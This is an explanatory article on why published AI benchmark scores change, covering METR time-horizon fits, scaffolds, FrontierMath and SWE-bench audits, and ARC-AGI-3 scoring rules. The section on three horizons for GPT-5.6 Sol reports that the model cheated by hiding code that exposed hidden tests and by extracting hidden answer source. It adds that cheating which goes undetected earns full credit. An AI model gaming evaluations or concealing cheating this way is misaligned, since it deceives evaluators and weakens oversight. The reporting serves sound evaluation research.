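| Model | METR's scaffold | Company's scaffold | Bootstrap samples in which the company's scaffold did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

For Opus 4.5, the result is almost a tie. For GPT-5, it leans towards METR's own scaffold, but the difference is not statistically significant.

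Jurkovic also checked whether technical problems had held the products back. He read their attempts at tasks where they did much worse than METR's scaffolds, found that the scoring code had sometimes rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and re-scored those attempts. He also suspected that 8 million tokens per attempt was too few for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so he repeated the measurement with 32 million, but the preliminary horizon barely changed.

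Some of the remaining failures came from running interactive products without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work, with nobody there to answer. In one attempt, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway.

The comparison is stronger evidence against a very large advantage for these products than against a moderate one. Jurkovic thinks extra prompting, for example to discourage models from giving up early, could improve results moderately. He also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might work much better in Codex, though he doubts it would more than double the horizon. An advantage of 20% or 30% would matter here, since several of the January 2026 revisions were no larger.

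### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of scaffold made a much larger difference. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published two scores for it, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Neither score replaced an earlier one, but the gap shows how far a score could move if an evaluator switched from one harness to the other.

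The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, the same two features OpenAI had tested in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

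| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the harness alone. At the same effort level, the difference between harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points. The model scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

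A different harness can raise other models' scores too. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a harness Nvidia built took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

The effect is probably so large because the games depend heavily on memory. A model has to discover the rules by experiment and then apply them over hundreds of moves, so it performs much worse if the harness discards what it has learned. METR compared scaffolds on software tasks, where a model can often see where it left off by reading the files it has already written. It is therefore hard to predict from one benchmark how much a scaffold will matter on another.

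Mixing the two harnesses exaggerates progress. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, and many reports compared this with Astra's 99.9% from the other harness. The Next Web acknowledges that its own launch coverage did so. Astra's score is nearly thirteen times as high in that comparison, but about eight times as high when both models use the Standard harness.

### Epoch AI's reruns on SWE-bench Verified

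On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI released version 2.0.0 of its SWE-bench Verified evaluation, with major upgrades to the scaffold, task environments, and token limits. It re-evaluated key earlier models with the new version and reports that their performance improved significantly.

Epoch's changelog does not give the scores before and after the three upgrades, so readers can't tell from it how large the improvement was or whether some models gained more than others. Even with those scores, it would be hard to tell which upgrade was responsible, because Epoch made all three together.

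As with METR's two suites, mixing versions is misleading. Comparing an old model's version 1 score with a new model's version 2 score would make progress look faster than it was. Epoch reduces this risk by showing only results from version 2.0.0 onwards in its default chart, but the chart covers a shorter history because Epoch reran only some of the earlier models.

Infrastructure can also determine which tasks count. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, for example when their tests need internet access. This could raise a model's score by at most 3.2 percentage points, if the model solved all the other tasks and none of these. Epoch expects a far smaller effect, since models have solved at least 11 of the 16 in other evaluations. OpenAI likewise used only 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

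### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each

Evaluators disagree about which scaffolding software to use. In its review of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI concludes that the scaffold determines performance as much as the model's abilities do. If so, when two companies report results from their own scaffolds, the difference between their scores partly reflects their software engineering.

Several evaluators therefore use one simple scaffold for every model. SWE-bench has a separate leaderboard on which every model works through a plain command line. Vals AI has used a similar setup so that the result depends on the model and not on the scaffold. The Center for AI Safety also chose a uniform scaffold for its dashboard to make the comparison fair, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. ARC Prize uses a simple scaffold partly because it believes that a future artificial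 general intelligence should be able to solve its games even with a minimal interface.

One objection is that people don't use models this way. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in its own products. The programmer Simon Willison points out that using the same prompt for every model is fair but doesn't measure the quality of the different harnesses. A LessWrong post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much of the recent improvement in practice came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR should test models with these products as well as with its own software. The post is wrong that METR had never done so, as a reply points out, and Jurkovic's results don't support the post's claim that METR's software is almost certainly worse. Its broader point is still reasonable, because a series that leaves out better scaffolds would miss real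 gains in what people can do with AI.

Using the same scaffold for every model removes one source of difference, but the scaffold may still suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it disadvantages them, perhaps more than other models. METR's results for GPT-4o and o3 suggest that even an ordinary software change can affect some models more than others.

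If an evaluator tries several scaffolds for each model and publishes the highest score, luck will tend to inflate that score. With two equally good scaffolds and the 13% variation estimated above for o3, this would add about 5% to the published horizon on average. METR largely avoids the problem because it chooses scaffolds on its separate development set.

The strongest available scaffold is better for safety decisions, because a score that is too low could leave a dangerous ability unnoticed. A common scaffold is more useful for comparing models, provided that it doesn't severely disadvantage some of them. An evaluator that has the resources to use both can publish both scores, as ARC Prize now plans to do, and label each one clearly.

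METR chooses a scaffold for each new model from those available when it tests the model. If scaffolds improve over time, some of the growth in time horizons comes from the scaffolds rather than the models. Measuring how much would require rerunning old models with newer scaffolds.

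## Repairing graders and changing what counts as success

An evaluator can also keep the same tasks and scaffold but change how it grades the attempts. Sometimes it corrects an error, like a wrong answer key, a problem that is impossible as written, or a test that rejects working code. At other times it changes a rule, such as how much credit a slow solution gets or what happens when a model cheats.

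When evaluators correct an error, such as a missing minus sign in an answer key, nobody has a reason to keep using the old score, because mathematicians can settle what the right answer is. But the rules for what counts as success are the evaluators' choice, so a score published before a rule change may still be accurate under the old rule.

### What broken problems do to scores

Suppose the graders for 10% of the problems in a benchmark reject correct answers. A model that can solve every problem scores 90%. If the affected problems are a random mix of easy and hard ones, a model that can solve 80% scores 72%, so the gap between the two models shrinks only slightly, from 20 points to 18.

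The distortion is worse when we compare how often strong models fail. A model that can solve 95% of the problems fails five times as often as one that can solve 99%. On the faulty benchmark they score 85.5% and 89.1%, so the weaker model seems to fail only 1.3 times as often. Faults in the benchmark cause more than nine in ten of the stronger model's apparent failures.

In practice the errors may well be concentrated in the hard problems, which are the most difficult to check. If only the stronger of two models can solve the broken problems, only that model loses points. True scores of 100% and 80% would then be reported as 90% and 80%, halving the gap.

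### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, written and checked by experts. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4, nearly all of them private. For each problem, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and the grader awards one point or none. If the answer key is wrong for a problem, every model that solves it correctly gets no point.

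Epoch AI made a small repair in January 2026 after finding faults in two Tier 4 problems, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. For one problem, only the grader was wrong, so Epoch regraded stored answers and credited GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three other settings of GPT-5.2. The other problem's statement was wrong, so the models needed new attempts. Epoch reran the models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort solved the corrected problem. GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort did not, probably by chance.

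Each of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 was worth 2.1 percentage points. GPT-5 Pro had solved six of them on Epoch's usual scaffold, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, so one more correct answer would raise that score by a sixth.

A much larger repair followed. In a notice dated 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June. The counts below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and the last column adds up the corrected and removed problems:

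| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The final count of 147 is more than a third of the problems, so roughly 30 of the errors must have been found after the May notice. Earlier human reviews had found that only about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied. In *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, the blogger abvx lists lost signs, off-by-one errors and mistakes in the checking code among the faults. The blogger also says GPT-5.5 reportedly helped find many of them, but gives no source.

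AI-assisted review probably works best on problems that AI models can solve, because a well-argued answer that differs from the key suggests the key may be wrong. Any remaining errors are therefore more likely to be in problems the models still can't solve.

The errors had made the benchmark look further from solved than it was. If every faulty problem in Tiers 1–3 rejected correct answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57% on version 1. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored a record 50% on those tiers, so the model may have been only about seven points below the highest possible score.

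Something similar happened in Tier 4. When Epoch tested GPT-5.4, models had solved 20 of the 48 private problems at least once across all runs, leaving 28 unsolved. The audit later found errors in about 18 of the 48. If no model could get credit for the flawed problems, they made up nearly two thirds of those that looked unsolved.

### Old and new FrontierMath scores

Model rankings on version 2 are similar, but scores are higher across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Digital Applied gives both an old and a new Tier 4 score for two systems, taking the new ones from a secondary leaderboard called LM Council. The middle column below is a calculation of what each system would have scored if Epoch had only removed the seven bad problems, assuming that the system had solved none of them:

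| System | Version 1 | Seven problems removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 41.5% (17 of 41) | 72.5% |
| AI co-mathematician (Google DeepMind) | 48% (23 of 48) | 56.1% (23 of 41) | 75.6% (31 of 41) |

Removing problems therefore accounts for only six to eight points of the increase, and most of the rest must come from the corrected problems or differences between runs.

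GPT-5.5's rise is hard to explain by the corrections alone. Its new score fits 29 correct answers out of 40, which suggests that one of the 41 private problems went unscored. Epoch corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4, so to get from 17 to 29 through the corrections alone, GPT-5.5 would have had to solve all 12 and repeat every earlier success. That would be surprising, since it had solved only 17 of the roughly 30 problems that had no errors. The corrected problems may have been unusually easy for it, especially if it helped to find the errors. Random variation or different run settings could also have added a few points. By comparison, the AI co-mathematician needed a net gain of only eight correct answers to reach its new score.

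The gap between the two systems shrank from about 13 points to three, but each new score has an error margin of about seven points. The co-mathematician's first run also had no limit on computing power, while other models had one, so the old gap was not a fair comparison.

Epoch added version 2 scores for only "a selection of notable models", including recent versions of Claude Opus, according to copies of its posts in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch kept the old results on a separate page.

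The versions are still easy to mix up. Digital Applied describes a more than fortyfold improvement from the launch in November 2024, when no model reached 2%, to Claude Fable 5's 88% in June 2026. The first score comes from the uncorrected problems, before Tier 4 existed, and the second from the corrected Tier 4. Models had improved enormously, but no single version of the test supports the fortyfold figure.

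### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

OpenAI found comparable faults in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real programming issues that Epoch reran with a new scaffold in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from the same month, describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they flagged.

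Auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the code and rejects other working solutions. Another 18.8% had tests that check for things the problem description never asked for.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, which are likely to have more faults. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. The audit also couldn't find problems that o3 passed every time only because the tests were too lenient. Correcting only the audited faults would therefore raise scores but never lower them. Epoch's review of FrontierMath did not have this bias in its design because it covered the whole set.

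An evaluator could recalculate old scores without rerunning any model by removing the 82 flawed problems from the stored results. A model that passed 400 of the 500 problems would have an original score of 80%. Its corrected score would be 96% (400 of 418) if it had passed none of the flawed problems, or 86% (359 of 418) if it had passed half of them, by luck or by guessing what the tests required. The correction differs between models, so nobody can estimate it from the headline score.

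In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to improve on SWE-bench Verified. According to a brief news summary, NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the audit found that about 30% of the 731 public tasks had faults serious enough to misrepresent a model's performance. Overly strict tests were again among the main causes.

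Neither audit appears to have led to corrected scores for earlier models. After the first, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Dropping a benchmark takes less work than repairing it and prevents new misleading scores, but the old ones remain published. Someone who finds an 80% score from 2025 can't tell how many of the tasks the model failed were possible to solve.

The table shows the score a perfect programmer or mathematician would get on each benchmark if graders rejected correct work on every flawed problem. The real limits are probably somewhat higher, since a model can sometimes pass a flawed problem.

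| Benchmark | Flawed problems | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, version 1 | 128 of 300 | 57% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, version 1 | 19 of 50 | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified | at least 82 of 500 | 84% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | about 219 of 731 | 70% |

### A new human baseline for ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's revision of ARC-AGI-3 in April 2026 was mainly a change of rule. These are the puzzle games on which the choice of harness later made such a difference to GPT-6 Astra's score. Each game has several levels, and a model gets more credit for a level if it needs fewer actions. The method in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) amounts to

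$$\text{level score} = \min\left(c,\ \left(\frac{H}{A}\right)^2\right)$$

where *A* is the number of actions the model took, *H* is the number a person needed, and *c* is the most that a level can earn. A level that the model doesn't complete earns nothing. Because of the square, a model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

According to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize changed the human baseline *H* on 14 April from the second-best person on each level to the median person. It also raised the cap *c* from 100% to 115%.

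ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason for each change. The second-best result on a single level was often partly luck, so the old baseline compared models with unusually lucky people. The old cap also meant that someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%, because the good levels could not make up for the bad one.

In a game with five equally weighted levels, suppose a player beats the baseline on four and scores 69% on the fifth by needing 20% more actions than the baseline. Under the old cap, the average is 94%. Under the new cap, those four levels can earn up to 115% each. If they do, the average exceeds 100%, and ARC Prize counts the game as 100%.

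The new baseline matters more for AI models, which were far below human efficiency. Suppose the second-best person finished a level in 20 actions and the median person in 30:

| Actions the model took | Old level score | New level score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 9% |
| 40 | 25% | 56% |
| 20 | 100% | 115% |

An inefficient model's score on this level more than doubles, while a model that was already at the cap gains only 15%.

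This could explain why both the best score and the leading model changed. In March, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In the April version of ARC Prize's paper, the best score is 0.50%, for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6's attempts were the same, its score doubled because the median person needed about 40% more actions than the second-best person on the levels that counted toward its score, since 1.4 squared is about two. Gemini no longer led, so its score can have risen by at most 35%. Perhaps it had earned more of its points on levels where it was already near the cap, or where the two human baselines were close together.

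The rule may not be the whole explanation. ARC Prize also updated several of the games on the same day, and if it reran any models, random variation would also have affected the scores. With scores this low, completing one extra level could change the order.

The change is tiny in percentage points, but it matters when people describe progress as a multiple. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness is 169 times the March record and 125 times the April one. Only the April record is a fair comparison, because Astra's score also came after the rule change.

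### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Rules on cheating can affect a score far more. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run on its ReAct scaffold. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

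METR's standard rule is to count a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated what would happen if it discarded those attempts, or counted them as successes:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The longest of these horizons is about 24 times the shortest, although the model, tasks and recorded attempts are the same. This difference is far larger than any change in METR's January 2026 revision. The confidence interval for the standard rule doesn't reach 71 hours because it is calculated with that rule held fixed.

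A made-up example shows how the results can differ so much. A model attempts a task six times, solving it honestly once, failing honestly twice and cheating three times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if METR discards the cheating attempts, and 67% if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats on all six attempts, the rate is 0% when cheating counts as failure and 100% when it counts as success, while discarding the attempts removes the task from the calculation.

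METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks when it discarded the cheating attempts. This left so few long tasks that the upper end of the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work.

Which treatment is right depends on what the model would have done if it had followed the rules. Counting cheating as failure is right if the model cheated only where it couldn't have succeeded honestly. Discarding the attempts where it cheated is right if the model would have done as well on them as on its honest attempts, which seems doubtful because a model may be more likely to cheat when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success is right only if the model could have solved every one of those tasks honestly, which is even less likely.

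The standard rule is therefore the most sensible of the three for a public chart, and it gives no credit for breaking a task's rules. But a model that takes a shortcut on a task it could have solved properly gets the same zero as a model that could not begin it. The standard rule is less suitable for safety decisions because, like a weak scaffold, it can understate what a model can do.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models in software and research work. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

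The rule also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that under the standard rule, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

Earlier in the year, METR measured GPT-5.4's horizon at 5.7 hours by the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits counted as successes, according to Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report. If those figures are right, the choice of rule changed GPT-5.4's horizon by a factor of 2.3, compared with about 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

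METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. If so, an evaluator could rerun the affected tasks with clearer prohibitions and measure how the model performs when it doesn't cheat, instead of guessing from attempts in which it did.

### How METR reviews suspicious attempts

METR can count cheating as failure only if it finds the cheating. Besides the manual checks, METR looks for it with language models and keyword searches, and reviewers settle any re-scoring before METR calculates the horizon. METR says the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

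An attempt that nobody flags keeps its original score. Undetected cheating therefore counts as success, and a model that hides its cheating well can get a longer horizon than one that cheats openly.

METR compared GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate with those of other models on the ReAct scaffold, so it must have checked at least some earlier models for cheating. That comparison doesn't cover models it ran on other scaffolds, such as GPT-5 on Triframe, or show that the checks were equally thorough. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before acting, which can make cheating easier to recognize. The language models that METR uses to flag cheating attempts have probably improved as well.

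METR's public update log, which runs to May 2026, has no entry for a second review of old attempts for cheating. The log also omits other changes, including the January 2026 switch to a new suite, so the missing entry is only weak evidence that no such review took place. METR did remove or repair tasks with known loopholes when it switched suites, which gave the models it re-estimated fewer chances to cheat.

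METR could review old attempts again without access to the old models, as long as it still has the recordings. If it found cheating that it had missed, those models' horizons would fall, and progress since then would look faster.

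## Correcting the statistical model

On 20 February 2026 METR published a 50% time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Eleven days later it cut the figure to just under 12 hours without running the model again. METR had found a mistake in how it fitted the curve, and could recalculate every horizon from stored results.

### The penalty in the fit

METR had described its method as finding the horizon *h* and slope *β* that make a model's successes and failures most probable. Its code did something slightly different. According to METR's March 2026 analysis, which Alexander Barry wrote, the code maximized

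$$10\sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,\big[S\log p + (1-S)\log(1-p)\big] \;-\; \beta^2$$

The sum measures how well the curve matches the results. The last term is a penalty that grows with the slope, so a steep curve had to match the results better than a shallow one to be chosen. As a result, every fitted curve was slightly too shallow.

Statisticians call such a penalty regularization, and they often use one to stop a fit from following noise in the data. But this one pulled the slope towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that a task's length doesn't affect a model's chance of success. Barry writes that there was no good reason to pull it that way. METR fixed the mistake by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which was simpler than removing the penalty from the code. The penalty is now 10,000 times weaker relative to the data and has no practical effect.

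The first figures for Opus 4.6 are still available in pages that copied them at the time. Blockchain News reported METR's announcement of 14.5 hours and its confidence interval, and Wikipedia's *METR* recorded the 80% horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by METR researcher Cotra (2026), gives the corrected interval.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | First published | After the correction | Change |
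|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 14 h 30 min | 11 h 59 min | −17% |
| 95% interval, lower end | 6 hours | 5.3 hours | −12% |
| 95% interval, upper end | 98 hours | 66 hours | −33% |
| 80% time horizon | 1 h 3 min | 1 h 10 min | +11% |

The upper end of the interval fell twice as much as the estimate. This is probably because the upper end depends on bootstrap draws with few failures on long tasks, where the penalty affected the slope more.

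The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. It had a larger effect on the earlier models' 80% horizons.

Both columns in METR's January 2026 comparison of the old and new task suites predate the correction. The comparison is still fair because the penalty affected both columns, but the newer column no longer shows METR's current estimates.

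The old figures also stayed in circulation after METR corrected them. In mid-March, the text of Wikipedia's article still gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes, while the table below gave 11 hours 59 minutes. The table also listed 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5, the same as METR's January figures. Wikipedia's editors had probably updated the table's figure for Opus 4.6 but not those for the older models.

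### Why the mistake raised some horizons and lowered others

The penalty contains only the slope, so METR's code was still free to choose the best *h* for whatever slope it ended up with. At the best *h*,

$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,(S-p) = 0$$

The weighted average of the predicted success rates across the suite equals the weighted average of the observed ones. A flatter curve can't change that average. It predicts less success on short tasks and more on long ones, and it crosses the steeper curve at a point in between. This point tends to lie above 50% success for a strong model, which passes most tasks, and below 50% for a weak model, which fails most of them.

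The illustration below uses made-up numbers, not METR's data. One curve stays fixed at 70% success on 200-minute tasks, and the other stays fixed at 30% success on 10-minute tasks. Both become slightly flatter, as they would under the penalty:

| | Slope 0.60 | Slope 0.55 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, 50% horizon | 821 minutes | 933 minutes | +14% |
| Strong model, 80% horizon | 81 minutes | 75 minutes | −8% |
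| Weak model, 50% horizon | 2.4 minutes | 2.1 minutes | −12% |
| Weak model, 80% horizon | 14.5 seconds | 10.3 seconds | −29% |

Flattening a curve moves the task length for every other success rate further from the fixed point. The strong model reaches 50% on tasks longer than 200 minutes, so its 50% horizon grows. It reaches 80% on shorter tasks, so its 80% horizon shrinks. The weak model reaches both rates on tasks shorter than 10 minutes, so both horizons shrink. Its 80% horizon shrinks more because 80% is much further from 30% than 50% is. This explains why the correction mattered more for the earlier models' 80% horizons.

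The published figures for Opus 4.6 closely match this pattern. Its two horizons imply a slope of about 0.53 before the correction and 0.60 after it. The curves from before and after the correction cross at about 71% success, on tasks of roughly two hours and 40 minutes.

Because the penalty raised strong models' 50% horizons and lowered weak models', it also exaggerated the gap between them.

### Failures on easy tasks

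Even with the penalty corrected, another influence still flattens the curves. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. When that happens, making the whole curve shallower can greatly improve the fit.

Suppose a model passes a very easy task in 90% of its attempts, while a steep curve predicts 99.9%. Lowering the prediction to 98% leaves it far from correct but adds 0.28 to the task's term in the sum. On a task that the model passes half the time, correcting a prediction of 60% to 50% adds only 0.02. The easy task therefore affects the fit about 14 times as much, although it is very weak evidence of how the model does on work that takes hours.

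Barry tested how much this matters by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell by a quarter, from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were at least as good on every task. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

Each model's curve has only one slope, so removing failures on easy tasks lets the curve be steeper everywhere, including for long tasks. Only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon changed substantially in this test. It was the strongest model at the time, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of its curve.

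### Other curves and a shared slope

Barry also fitted eleven alternatives to METR's curve. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so even the easiest task has some chance of failure. He based that number loosely on human reliability research, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Another uses a Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis and treats a failed task like a death. Others keep METR's curve but minimize squared errors, which reduces the influence of predictions near 0% or 100%. The simplest averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

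For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon could be as low as 7.8 hours, or the 80% horizon as high as 2 hours 20 minutes. Estimates for other models generally changed less. Barry wanted to find the range of possible results and did not spend much time on each alternative, so he warns that some may contain mistakes.

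The most interesting alternative gives every AI model the same slope and lets only the horizon differ. If slopes are regularized, pulling them toward the average slope of all models makes more sense than pulling them toward zero. When Barry tried this, the predictions kept improving as he strengthened the pull, which in the limit gives every model the same slope.

He compared the methods by cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit. For each AI model and each task family, he left out the model's attempts at that family, refitted the curve and predicted the missing results. This is stricter than leaving out single tasks, because the model's result on a near-duplicate task could reveal the missing one. He scored the predictions by squared error and by the probability they gave to the actual results, and the shared slope did best on both measures.

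Based on other figures in METR's analysis, a shared slope would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to about 8.4 hours and raise its 80% horizon to about 1 hour 36 minutes. This change is larger than the March correction and has better evidence behind it. METR's original fit, with the mistaken penalty, predicted the missing results about as well as the corrected one, so cross-validation would not have exposed the mistake. It needed correcting because METR's numbers did not follow from the method it had described.

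But a model that predicts better on average may not give a better horizon for a particular AI model. If Opus 4.6 really does fail easy tasks and solve hard ones more often than its predecessors, its true slope is shallower than theirs, and a shared slope would hide the difference. Barry's result suggests that slopes estimated separately for each AI model from this suite reflect more noise than real differences between models.

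Some other choices matter little. Dropping the weights that reduce the influence of large task families changes horizons by less than 10%.

### Noise in the human times

METR's fit also treats the listed time each task takes a human as exact. These times contain large errors, which flatten the curve as the penalty did. Some tasks take less time than listed and others take more, so success rates differ less between listed lengths than they would if the times were right.

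Capping all tasks at eight hours lowers recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%, but this is only a partial check because it doesn't correct errors below the cap, such as a six-hour estimate for a two-hour task. Barry therefore also tried SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which relies on noise being easier to add to data than to remove.

He first measured the noise in the task times. He compared repeated times for tasks that people had completed more than once, and compared estimates with measured times for tasks that had both. He described the errors as multiplicative, with a standard deviation in the natural logarithm of 0.78 for a single human attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. Averaging four successful attempts halves the typical error on the logarithmic scale.

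He then created 200 versions of the data with extra noise, refitted the curve to each, and repeated this for different amounts of noise. If *λ* is the amount added, with *λ* = 1 meaning as much again as the data already contain, he described the average effect on the horizon as

$$\frac{\text{horizon with added noise}}{\text{published horizon}} = e^{b\lambda}$$

After estimating *b*, he set *λ* to −1, which represents removing the existing noise. For Opus 4.6, his result implies that doubling the noise raises the 50% horizon by about 56% on average, so removing the noise would lower the horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

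The adjustment also brings different methods closer together. The unadjusted figures for the last three methods below come from working back from METR's percentages, so they are approximate:

| Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Before noise adjustment | After noise adjustment | After adjustment, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected fit | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| With a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
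| With a shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 hours | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The adjustment reduces the amount by which the highest of the four estimates exceeds the lowest from 43% to 15%. This closer agreement is encouraging, but all four adjusted estimates depend on the same assumptions about the noise, so they could all be wrong in the same way.

SIMEX also extrapolates from data with added noise to data with none, where nobody can test it. Even where Barry could test it, individual results varied widely. When he added as much noise as the data already contained, Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. One flexible curve, when fitted to the noisier data, sometimes never crossed 50%, so it gave no horizon. He concludes that noise could account for roughly 30% of the strongest models' 50% horizons, but he can't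 rule out anything between 0% and 60%.

For models before Opus 4.5, the adjustment did not substantially change the 50% horizon. It raised the 80% horizon of models in general by perhaps about 20%, with an uncertainty range of 0% to 50%. Barry said the noise in the human times was the part of the analysis he was least sure about. METR revisited the subject in November 2026, in the update by Kinniment and colleagues.

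### Difficulty for people and for AI models

Even if the human times were exact, METR's formula would assume that difficulty for AI models rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so that going from one minute to ten minutes adds as much difficulty as going from one hour to ten hours. Barry left a statistical model without that assumption for later work. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, built two such models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1.

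They started from the shared-slope fit, which in their tests beat METR's standard fit on 11 of 12 measures. Their simpler model replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve *f*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

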